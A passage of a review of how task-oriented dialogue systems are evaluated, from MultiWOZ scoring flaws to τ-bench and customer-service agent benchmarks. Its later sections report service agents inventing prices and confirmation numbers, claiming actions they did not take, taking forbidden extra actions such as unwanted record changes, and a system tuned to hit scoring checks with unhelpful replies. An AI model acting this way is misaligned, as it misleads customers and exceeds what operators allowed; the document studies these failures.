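Nekvinda and Dušek extended the check to 13 systems and scored all their replies with the same program. The groups had used five styles of delexicalisation. For example, one clerk says that the Cafe Jello Gallery has a free entrance fee. In one style this becomes "[attraction_name] has a free entrance fee", in another "[value_name] has a [value_price] entrance fee", and in a third the café's name is mistakenly replaced with "[address]". Only 17.5% of the replies with placeholders were identical in all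 five styles.

BLEU compares a system's reply with the clerk's reply. Research groups had rewritten the clerks' replies in different styles before scoring, so they had measured their systems against different texts. Changing the style moved a system's BLEU by up to about two points and sometimes changed how the systems ranked. With one style, UBAR scored 17.6 and AuGPT, another GPT-2 system, scored 16.8. With AuGPT's own style, UBAR scored 16.7 and AuGPT scored 17.0.

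The groups also disagreed about when an offer counts as correct. Suppose the tracker misses a visitor's request for an expensive hotel, and the search returns ten hotels, three of them expensive. Some scoring programs draw one of the ten at random as the system's offer, and the dialogue passes three times in ten. Others pass the dialogue if any of the ten is suitable, so it always passes. Nekvinda and Dušek's program requires all ten to be suitable, so it fails.

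Some programs are even more lenient. If the belief state contains a hotel's name, they search by that name and ignore the visitor's other conditions. The recorded conversation often contains the right name because the human clerk found the hotel and mentioned it, so the system gets credit for a hotel that the clerk found.

The table compares the published scores of six systems with Nekvinda and Dušek's. UBAR's published figures here are for training on MultiWOZ 2.1.

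| Replies from | Belief state | Inform, published | Inform, re-scored | Success, published | Success, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | Its own | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| UBAR | Its own | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SOLOIST | Its own | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| AuGPT | Its own | 91.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 60.5 |
| HDSA | Oracle | 82.9 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| LAVA | Oracle | 97.5 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
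| Human clerks | Labels | – | 93.7 | – | 90.9 |

DAMD's Inform rate is 73.7 under lenient rules, close to the published figure, so those rules had hidden how often it misunderstood requests. Nekvinda and Dušek attribute UBAR's high published scores to correct labels that its developers used during the test. HDSA scored higher because the new program's database search recognises different spellings of the same name or time.

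UBAR's lead over SOLOIST in the combined score, one of the main results of the GPT-2 period, shrinks from about ten points to between one and three and a half, depending on the placeholder style. The remaining lead comes entirely from BLEU, and SOLOIST is slightly ahead on Success.

LAVA scores higher than the human clerks on both measures. Its training used the Success rate as a reward, so a high score was expected. Another system, HDNO, reached a re-scored Success rate of 83.4 using 103 different words across the test set, where the clerks used 1,407.

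These disagreements matter more because most developers did not test their systems in conversation. Of the 13 papers, seven reported only Inform, Success and BLEU, four also had people rate single replies, and two had people hold whole conversations with the system.

### Test tasks that the systems had already seen

MultiWOZ splits its dialogues at random into training, validation and test sets. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of the 1,000 user tasks in the test set also occur in the training or validation data. Every slot value in the test set also appears in the training data, and only 12 combinations of domain, slot and value are new.

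A system could, in theory, memorise the whole database and answer without searching it. The test does not measure how a system would handle a restaurant that opened last week, a situation that arises constantly in a real booking service. Yang and colleagues' experiment is a better guide. They left one domain out of UBAR's training, and its scores fell sharply.

The database also does not record whether a table or room is free. While collecting the dialogues, the researchers sometimes told the clerk to refuse a booking so that the visitor would have to change plans. During the test, some systems receive the recorded outcome of each booking and others guess it. Neither method tests whether a system can find out if a booking went through, which is among the things a customer most needs to know.

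### When the visitor answers a question that nobody asked

Even a perfectly standardised program would leave a deeper problem, because the visitor's lines stay the same whatever the system writes. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, defines a static test as a fixed set of pairs (hₜ, yₜ), where hₜ is the conversation up to turn t and yₜ is the target reply. In an interactive test, each reply the system writes affects what it reads at the next turn.

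*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "policy mismatch" for the problem that arises when a system's next move differs from that of the clerk in the recorded dialogue. In its example, a visitor is looking for an Indian restaurant. The recorded clerk said there were five and asked about the price range, and the visitor answered, "Expensive would be great." The system under test also reports five restaurants but asks which part of town the visitor prefers, which is an equally sensible question. Because the visitor's next line is taken from the recording, the reply is still "Expensive would be great," which doesn't answer the system's question.

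The system now has to continue a conversation in which the visitor seems to have ignored its question. In another example, the system asks where a taxi should pick the visitor up, and the visitor replies with an arrival time.

Wu and colleagues examined how often a system loses points for a reasonable reply that differs from the recorded one. They drew 30 replies at random from dialogues in which their own GPT-2 system had scored zero on both Inform and Success, and judged that 19 were not mistakes. Typically, the recorded clerk had named a restaurant at once, while the system had first asked what kind of food the visitor wanted. Of the other 11 replies, six asked for something the visitor had already said, three ignored a request such as one for a phone number, and two concerned the wrong domain. The sample is small and the system's developers did the judging, so the share of false failures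 is uncertain, though it is unlikely to be negligible.

BLEU has the same problem. MTTOD, the T5 system that led the MultiWOZ rankings, averages 19.5, but Cheng and colleagues found that 4,686 of its 7,372 replies score below 1. Most of its replies share almost no phrases with the clerk's, and the minority that resemble the clerk's raise the average.

Yang and colleagues noticed that a recorded dialogue can also raise a system's score, because the history contains the clerk's correct replies in place of the system's own earlier mistakes.

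### Strong components in weak systems

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether systems built from high-scoring components also perform well as a whole. They assembled 16 complete systems from published components. Four were pipelines with separate components, ten merged some of the components, and two, including DAMD, were single networks; none of the 16 used GPT-2.

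Each system received the same 1,000 tasks, of which 328 covered one domain, 549 covered two and 123 covered three. A simulated user played the visitor, following hand-written rules to work through a list of things to say and ask, using sentences taken from the data. A conversation succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system gave every requested detail and offered something that met every condition.

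Four of the systems differed only in the component that tracks the visitor's request. The comparison of their scores is the clearest result of the experiment:

| Tracker | Turns with a fully correct belief state (recorded dialogues) | Tasks completed by the whole system (simulated user) |
|---|---|---|
| MDBT | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% |

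COMER tracked requests correctly three times as often as MDBT on recorded dialogues, but the system built on it was no better than the one built on MDBT. The systems built on the four trackers were all far behind a pipeline that completed 80.9% of tasks. This pipeline used BERT, a pretrained model for analysing text, to label each sentence, then updated the belief state by simple rules. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the gap to the four trackers recording conditions such as area and price but not what the visitor is trying to do. If the visitor asks the system to confirm the time of a booking, no slot value changes, so the next component receives no indication that the visitor asked a question.

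The reversal was even larger for the components that write the replies. A neural network that composed sentences had a BLEU score of 51.6, compared with 33.1 for a program that picked a human sentence of the right type from the data. In otherwise identical systems, however, the success rate was 43.0% with the neural network and 80.9% with the program. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving out a detail or adding a wrong one does more harm than unusual wording.

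Errors also build up over a conversation. In a sample dialogue, the system with the SUMBT tracker misses the price range, chooses badly as a result, and never supplies the postcode, so the simulated user keeps asking for it until the conversation fails. Longer tasks give more opportunities for such errors. On 100 tasks of each length, DAMD completed 65% of tasks with one domain, 34% with two and 12% with three. The best pipeline's completion rate fell from 87% with one domain to 69% with three.

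Takanobu and colleagues then hired 100 crowd workers to converse with each of five systems:

| System | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with BERT and rules | 80.9% | 62% |
| SUMBT tracker, rules | 27.8% | 27% |
| BERT, rules, LaRL | 47.7% | 23% |
| SUMBT tracker, LaRL | 40.4% | 14% |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% |

The simulated user identified the best system but greatly overestimated four of the five. Its ranking below first place was unreliable, because the system it ranked last did at least as well with people as the three above it. With 100 people per system, differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance. Takanobu and colleagues attribute most of the drop from simulated to human users to the crowd workers' language, which was freer than that of the MultiWOZ dialogues on which both the systems and the simulated user depended. They conclude that simulation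 is good enough for the early stages of development.

### The GPT-2 system that won with people

The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge provided the same kind of comparison for a GPT-2 system. Twelve teams entered its main MultiWOZ task. The organisers, Kim and colleagues, ran every entry against a simulated user, removed the weakest, and had crowd workers talk to the rest.

The system that did best with the simulated user combined BERT with elaborate hand-written rules and completed 88.8% of tasks. *End-to-End Neural Pipeline for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems using GPT-2* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the GPT-2 system that did best with people, which completed 68.3% of tasks against 56.5% for the organisers' baseline. The runner-up with people completed 65.8%, so the BERT system must have scored at least about 23 points lower with people than with the simulated user.

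Ham and colleagues' system reached only 78.6% with the simulated user. They attribute most of the shortfall to the simulated user, whose language-understanding component often misinterpreted the system's replies.

Scores on recorded dialogues would have predicted an even worse result. With correct belief states supplied, the system scored 77.0 on Inform, 69.2 on Success and 6.0 on BLEU. The usual formula combines these into a score of 79.1, the lowest of the six systems that Ham and colleagues list. BLEU was very low because GPT-2 has a large vocabulary, so the system often used words that the clerks never did.

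Crowd workers rated the appropriateness of the winning system's replies at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for the runner-up. Ham and colleagues chose nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 for the system after trying several methods with people, although greedy sampling had done better with the simulated user. Budzianowski and Vulić had found that nucleus sampling lowered their scores on recorded dialogues, as had Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, so a developer who relied on those results would have rejected it.

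Results on recorded dialogues and in live conversation sometimes agree. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (2020) reports that SOLOIST's results with people, in the same setting as the challenge, were consistent with its results on recordings. It attributes SOLOIST's lead to extra pretraining on other task dialogues, which prepared the model for crowd workers whose language was more varied than the language in MultiWOZ.

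### Was MultiWOZ solved?

To remove policy mismatch without paying people for every test, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small T5 model to play the visitor. The model starts with the full task, replies to each system message as the visitor, and removes each item from the task once the conversation has dealt with it. The conversation ends when no items are left, when it has gone on too long, or when one side says goodbye.

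| System | Inform, recorded visitor | Inform, simulated visitor | Success, recorded visitor | Success, simulated visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9 | 95.1 | 82.8 | 92.0 |
| PPTOD | 92.0 | 91.5 | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| MTTOD | 94.3 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| MTTOD after joint training | – | 98.0 | – | 97.1 |

All three systems completed more tasks when the visitor could respond to them. Inform barely changed for PPTOD and MTTOD, so their gain came from supplying the details the visitor asked for. MTTOD led on recordings and UBAR led in conversation, but only by a point, which could easily be chance.

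The last row comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. In each round, Cheng and colleagues drew 200 tasks from the training data and had MTTOD talk with the simulated visitor. Both models received a reward of 1 if the conversation fulfilled the task and 0 otherwise. They updated one model while holding the other fixed, then swapped. Inform averaged 98.0 and Success 97.1 over five runs. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the dataset might be solved and that flawed tests had held earlier scores down.

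The first part of their argument is persuasive because MTTOD's Success rate rose by nearly six points, without any reinforcement learning, once the visitor could respond. Some of its failures on recorded dialogues were therefore due to the test itself.

The figure of 97.1 is much weaker evidence. Both models were small versions of T5 fine-tuned on the same dialogues, and the joint training rewarded the visitor as well as the system. That reward favours a visitor who phrases requests in the way the system handles best. Cheng and colleagues report the improved system's results only with the visitor trained alongside it. They ran no test with people and restrict their conclusion to the simulated setting.

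Their own examples show another drawback of the joint training. When a visitor asks for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the system answers "Cote is cb21uf" and adds the phone number. Cote is the restaurant and cb21uf is its postcode, so the reply contains everything the scoring program checks for, but a visitor might not understand it.

To measure quality, Cheng and colleagues calculated how predictable each reply was to a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on MultiWOZ:

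S = −(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the length of the reply, and y₁, y₂ and so on are its words. A lower score means more predictable text. MTTOD scored 0.79 before joint training and 0.87 after. A second measure, a classifier's estimate of how well neighbouring turns fit together, fell from 97.1 to 93.8.

These scores are consistent with a loss of quality but can't establish it, because the human clerks' replies scored 1.44, worse than any system's, as people vary their phrasing. The awkward replies are stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues also tried adding the quality scores to the reward, which made training unstable. When the reward included predictability, the Success rate ranged from 79.6 to 96.9 across five runs.

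By then, MultiWOZ was probably no longer useful for ranking the best systems, since several completed about nine in ten of its tasks with a cooperative simulated visitor. The experiment doesn't show how many they would have completed with real visitors.

### Predicting human judgement from recordings

Simulated visitors take work to build for every new domain. In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues looked for a score that needs only recorded dialogues but avoids policy mismatch. They used a critic, a model that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action. The critic is "offline" because it learns only from existing recordings.

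The critic reads the visitor's task, the conversation so far and a reply, and outputs an estimate Q. Training adjusts it until its estimates at neighbouring turns agree:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

Here sₜ is the state of the conversation at turn t, aₜ is the clerk's recorded reply, and rₜ is the reward, which is 0 until the last turn and then 1 if the dialogue succeeded. π(sₜ₊₁) is the reply the system under test would give at the next turn. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reply that leads to success two turns later is worth 0.81.

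At each turn, the critic's input is the recorded history plus the system's latest reply, so visitors' answers always follow the questions that prompted them. A system's score is the critic's average estimate at the start of the test dialogues, not the percentage of conversations that succeed.

Lubis and colleagues compared this score with crowd workers' judgements. The workers held 400 conversations with each of four systems and reported whether they had achieved their goal. HDSA and LAVA appear in the table of re-scored systems above. LAVA+PLAS is a variant of LAVA that Lubis and colleagues trained with a critic's estimate as its reward.

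| System | Success on recordings | Critic's score | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2 | 52.5 | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4 | 51.8 | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| LAVA | 94.8 | 49.0 | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| HDSA | 74.5 | 49.0 | 25.9% | 55.3% |

The system with the lowest Success rate on recorded dialogues performed by far the best with people. Across the four systems, the correlation with success in conversations with people was −0.46 for Success on recorded dialogues, 0.76 for the critic's scores and 0.99 for results with the simulated user.

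These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only four systems, and one of them, AuGPT, largely determines the result. Without AuGPT, the correlation with human evaluation is about 0.46 for the critic and 0.48 for Success on recorded dialogues, so the critic has no advantage among the other three systems.

The test on recorded dialogues also gave HDSA and LAVA correct belief states, while AuGPT had to produce its own. In conversations with people, HDSA and LAVA relied on a separate tracker that got the whole belief state right in only 52% of turns, so some of their sharp drop in performance came from losing the correct belief states.

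The two versions of LAVA provide the most informative comparison. The original LAVA learned with recorded Success as its reward, and it scores 21 points higher than LAVA+PLAS on that measure. LAVA+PLAS learned from a critic and has the higher critic score. People succeeded equally often with both. The critic is a sounder measure in principle, but a system can learn to score well on either measure without becoming more useful.

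AuGPT's developers picked their final version by its results with a simulated user, although other versions scored better on recorded dialogues (*AuGPT*, 2021). Lubis and colleagues credit AuGPT's success to GPT-2's pretraining and to the additional dialogue collections in its training data, which gave it a better command of language than the other three systems.

### When recorded scores are too high and when they are too low

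Scores on recorded dialogues overestimated success in conversation mainly for systems that had learned most of what they knew from MultiWOZ. LAVA scored 95% on recordings but 63% with people, and DAMD scored 60% and 23%. The scores on recordings were inflated because the test supplied correct information, the developers had trained the system on the measure itself, or the users in the test spoke like those in the training data. The overestimate is larger for tasks that span several domains, because a live system's early mistakes affect the rest of the conversation.

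Scores on recorded dialogues underestimated success in conversation mainly for systems with broad pretraining, which can hold a sensible conversation that differs from the recorded one. The gap was especially wide for general models not fine-tuned on booking dialogues. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, gave ChatGPT written instructions and a few example dialogues. It completed 44% of recorded dialogues when it had to produce its own belief states. Six annotators with a background in linguistics or language technology then held 25 conversations with it, and 76% succeeded. Tk-Instruct, a smaller open model, rose from 19% on recorded dialogues to 64% in conversation.

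The annotators could repair misunderstandings, and needed about one clarification or correction per conversation with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Tk-Instruct. Many of the failures on recordings were ones a second attempt can fix, such as a belief state in the wrong format or a slot filled with the visitor's own word instead of the database's term. With only 25 conversations, ChatGPT's true success rate could be from under 60% to about 90%, but even the low end is above 44%.

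Visitors can also judge a system too generously. Hudeček and Dušek inspected about 20 failed dialogues for each model and found hallucinations in roughly 10–20% of them, such as offers of places that aren't in the database. A visitor can't tell during the conversation that such a place doesn't exist.

Broad pretraining doesn't always reverse the ranking. *JMultiWOZ* (2024) describes a Japanese counterpart of MultiWOZ and a trial in which about 40 crowd workers talked to each of four systems. In Japanese, the order on recordings matched the order with people exactly:

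| System | Turns with a fully correct belief state (recorded dialogues) | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 77% | 75.0% |
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 59% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 36% | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 25% | 24.4% |

In an earlier English trial, which *JMultiWOZ* cites for comparison, GPT-4 did best in conversation with people, at 76.2%, followed by a fine-tuned T5 at 66.7% and GPT-3.5 at 57.1%. On English recordings, T5 had tracked requests correctly in 64% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 27%, a much wider gap than in the trial with people. The same general model could thus outperform a fine-tuned one in one language and trail it in another.

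## Tests with simulated customers, working tools and company rules

Newer tests usually use neither fine-tuning nor the example dialogues that ChatGPT and GPT-4 received. Researchers give a general model a company's written rules and tools for looking up and changing records, and a second language model plays the customer.

The latest results vary widely from test to test. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ranked Claude Fable 5 first on airline tasks on October 22, 2026, with a success rate of 80.2%. In early December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, in which the agent has to find the rules in several hundred documents, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 business tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed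 83.6%, but Claude Fable 5 was not tested. All these figures are ordinary success rates, which are higher than pass^k, the chance of succeeding in every one of several attempts.

### Written rules in place of labelled dialogues

SimpleTOD and UBAR learned what to do from thousands of labelled dialogues, and they could search the database but not change it. In 2024 Sierra, a company that makes AI service agents, released τ-bench, a test that gives models a rulebook for an online shop or an airline instead of labelled dialogues.

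Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe an updated version of τ-bench in *τ²-Bench*. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has six tools for looking up records and seven for changing them. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools of each kind. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

At each step, the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool. The result of a call is added to the text that the model reads at the next step, so there is no separate belief state to label. A company can change its refund conditions by editing the rulebook, whereas a fine-tuned GPT-2 would have needed training on new dialogues. But the tools will carry out some actions that the rules forbid, so compliance depends heavily on the model reading and applying the rules correctly.

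### One airline task from request to check

In one airline task, the customer has a basic economy ticket and wants to change the flight. The model playing the customer gets an instruction that states the customer's goal and preferences. The agent can't see this instruction, so it has to ask what the customer wants.

The agent looks up the reservation, JK9O19. The airline's rules do not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the agent has to refuse the change, but it can offer to cancel the reservation and book a new flight. The customer decides just to cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool with the reservation number, which changes the reservation's status in the database to "cancelled".

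When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and the agent fails if they differ. If the only correct change is to cancel reservation JK9O19, the agent would fail if it changed the flight as the customer first asked, cancelled a different reservation, or booked a flight that nobody wanted. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer particular facts.

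This design fixes two problems with MultiWOZ. The customer answers the question the agent asked, so policy mismatch doesn't arise. The test also shows whether a booking or cancellation went through, because the agent makes the change itself.

### What the final database does not show

The database check does not cover what the agent tells the customer, apart from any facts the task requires. Suppose the agent cancels JK9O19 correctly but promises a refund within two days, though the rules contain no such promise. The agent still passes because the database is correct.

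Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often passing conversations contain problems of this kind in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models four times on every τ-bench task. GPT-5 then read each conversation alongside the company rules and judged whether the agent had followed the rules, described them correctly, reported records correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

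| Tasks | Model | Passed the τ-bench check | Also passed all six of the judge's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Retail | Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Retail | Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Airline | Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Airline | Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of passing runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. Mistral Large 3 did better than Kimi K2 Thinking on the retail tasks by the usual measure, but worse when the conversation was also scored. Mistral Large 3 often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details.

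Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations that had passed but that the judge had faulted, and agreed with the judge in about 95% of them. False alarms were therefore rare, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, also graded its own conversations along with the other models'. The last column treats every violation alike, so an agent fails for misdescribing a minor rule as well as for inventing a confirmation number. It measures how many conversations were free of faults, which is a stricter standard than how many customers came to no harm.

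A few passes were accidental because the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out.

### When the customer also has to do something

Customers in the shop and airline tasks can only talk. Barres and colleagues added a third domain, telephone support, in which the customer may have to restart a phone or turn off airplane mode. The model playing the customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone.

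A program builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it (such as switching airplane mode on), the tool calls that fix it (switching it off) and a check of the final state (the phone has service). Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, and the test uses 114 of them. The program confirms that the listed fixes solve each task and that the task remains unsolved until the last fix.

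GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks, the highest exact telecom score that Barres and colleagues give. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably do much better.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from working with a customer, Barres and colleagues removed the customer, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it control the phone itself. Success rates rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Working out the fix was still hard for long tasks, since success in the normal setting fell almost to zero when a task needed more than seven actions.

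The simulated customers also varied. One was a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and only gives information when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. A test with one generic customer may therefore give a poor idea of how an agent copes with different people.

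Annotators found at least one mistake by the simulated customer in 47% of 100 airline conversations, 40% of 50 retail conversations and 16% of 50 telecom conversations. Most did no harm, but in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations, the mistake made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the goal. The simulated customer therefore causes some of the failures counted against an agent. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, which limit what the customer can do and report.

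### Wrong answer keys and rising scores

An answer key can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a leaderboard for AI agents at Princeton University, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds: wrong passenger details, answers that break the airline's rules, ambiguous instructions, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

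*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks whose answer keys break the company's rules. In the first, an airline may issue a certificate for a delayed flight only after it has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, but the answer key includes a 150-dollar certificate, so an agent must break the rules to pass. In the second, a retail task, the key requires exchanging an item for the identical item, although the shop's rules require a different option.

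Scores are much higher without the faulty tasks. The highest score that Princeton HAL lists for all 50 tasks is 58.8%, while its *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores up to 83.1% on the 26 tasks that remain after the faulty ones are removed. If one agent achieved both, it passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Part of the gap could be because the faulty tasks are also harder, since a complicated task gives its author more chances to make a mistake.

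| Model | Who ran the test | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Barres and colleagues, 2025 | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | Cao and colleagues, 2026 | 60% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | OpenRouter, October 2026 | 80.2% | – |

Scores have risen, but these figures come from different versions of the test. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the current release, reports that it has more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. According to a description quoted by Future AGI, which writes about testing AI, the fixes corrected wrong expected actions, clarified instructions and removed impossible conditions. The same model would probably score higher on the new release, so the table can't show how much of the 24-point rise on airline tasks is due to better models.

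Leaked answers can also raise scores. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one type of agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

### Seven hundred bank documents

Many companies' rulebooks are too long to fit into a model's instructions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank whose rules, products and procedures are spread over 698 documents. Its 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.52 tool calls each, and one requires 33 calls. Only the documents mention 51 of the tools, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't use the tool it needs.

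In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card. Given the customer's recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent has to find the rules, check the transactions, and explain why it can't do what the customer asked.

Shi and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with several ways of reaching the documents:

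| What the agent had | Best first-try success |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in its instructions | about 12% |
| A search tool | 24.7% |
| A command line for searching the files | 25.5% |
| Only the documents the task needed | 39.7% |

The 2% comes from two tasks that check whether the agent says it has no information. Putting every document in the instructions worked less well than searching, even though the models had room for all of them, so irrelevant documents make the task harder.

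In the last row, the models received the right documents, so the results show how well they applied the rules without having to find them. GPT-5.2, the best model with the command line, gained only about seven points, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15. Even the best model in this row failed three tasks in five, so better search alone would have left most of the failures in place.

Artificial Analysis reports a score of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, twice the best result with search in Shi and colleagues' tests. It is also higher than any score in their tests with the right documents supplied, although Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and the conditions may differ. The top three models are within 0.8 points of one another, less than one task out of 97, so their order means little.

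### Scenarios from real support calls

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is based on real calls, whereas the people who built the bank invented its customers' problems. The researchers work at Dialpad, whose products include customer-support tools, and used about 350,000 call transcripts from client organisations in ten industries.

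A language model extracted the steps that human representatives had taken, and grouping similar sequences produced 858 workflows. Automatic checks cut these to 130, and experts approved 80. A model then wrote 1,800 scenarios based on the approved workflows, with invented customers who might be efficient, frustrated or vague. Another model simulated the tools by writing their responses. Only the workflows come from real calls, so the test provides little evidence of how real callers speak.

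Laskar and colleagues kept the 500 best scenarios that GPT-5.5 could complete. This removed scenarios that no agent could solve, but also any that were too hard for GPT-5.5, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would handle everything in the original calls. However, Laskar and colleagues also kept the models' step-by-step reasoning to a minimum where they could, which may have lowered the scores.

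They first used rule-based checks to test whether the agent had called every required tool, recovered from any attempt to use a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Five AI judges then rated the conversation as a whole. To pass, an agent had to reach an appropriate outcome, follow the workflow and safety rules closely, and not claim any action it hadn't taken.

| Model | Rule-based checks | Strictest judge (GPT-5.5) | Most lenient judge (Gemma 4 31B) | Mean of five judges |
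|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 25.0% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 21.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 10.8% |

GPT-5.4 had the best result of the 17 models under both methods, but half of its passes were overturned when the judges considered the whole conversation. For weaker models, even the ranking from the rule-based checks was misleading. Ministral 8B did better than Qwen3.5-9B on those checks, but every judge ranked it lower.

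### How far the AI judges agreed

Two judges gave the same verdict on 84.2% of conversations, averaged over all ten pairs. This sounds high, but most conversations failed, so two judges who failed most of them at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of conversations on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a conversation. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.524, which researchers usually call moderate. With agreement at 84.2%, that implies the judges would agree by chance on roughly 67% of conversations, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

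The five AI judges ranked the models similarly, and all put GPT-5.4 first, but they disagreed about how many conversations were good enough. Their pass rates for GPT-5.4 differed by as much as 24.8 points, more than the gap between the average pass rates of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B. A company that uses one AI judge to decide whether its service agent is ready could therefore reach the opposite decision with another judge. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare the judges with, so it is unclear which pass rate is most accurate.

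### Stricter checks by program

Banerjee and colleagues, who work at the business-software company Salesforce, relied less on AI judges. Each of their 555 tasks has its own list of checks, and programs carry out nearly all of them. They cover the actions the agent must take, the details it must enter, the order of the steps, the final records, and actions or changes that the task forbids. A judge model looks only at the content of the replies. If each check c gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the result is their product:

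Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

A single failed check makes the result 0. In one conversation, the agent charged a customer's $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on the reply, the action and the order of the steps all passed, but the check on the records failed because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

Customer support was the hardest of the nine domains. The sixteen systems averaged 56.4% on it, compared with 77.2% on travel, the next hardest. Gemini 3.8 Flash led overall with 83.6% but completed 63.2% of the support tasks. Muse Glimmer 30B did best on support, with 68.0%, although it came twelfth overall. A company that chose a support agent by overall score would greatly overestimate how well it handles support tasks and would overlook the system that did best on them.

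The checks are only as reliable as the lists they use. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that each task has a solution that passes, but other acceptable solutions may still fail. Cao and colleagues found this fault, among others, in τ-bench.

### Faults that recur

Cao and colleagues' judge flagged 171 cases in which an agent had carried out a harmful action that the rules or the task did not allow. In 155 of them, a comparison with the answer key confirmed that the agent had taken an extra action. On the 165 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench that contain an explicit prohibition, agents broke it in about 9% of attempts. In another 24%, they obeyed it but did not complete the permitted work.

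Such actions can do harm because they change records. Cuadron and colleagues measured the difference between the number of record changes an agent made and the number in a successful conversation. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change multiplied the odds of success by 0.13, which would reduce an 80% chance of success to about 34%. Each extra or missing lookup multiplied the odds by 0.96, an effect that could be due to chance. Part of this contrast comes from how τ-bench scores agents. They pass by leaving the database in the right state, so an unwanted change nearly always fails the task, while an unnecessary lookup can't affect the database. Still, a real customer would also mind an unwanted cancellation far more than an unnecessary search.

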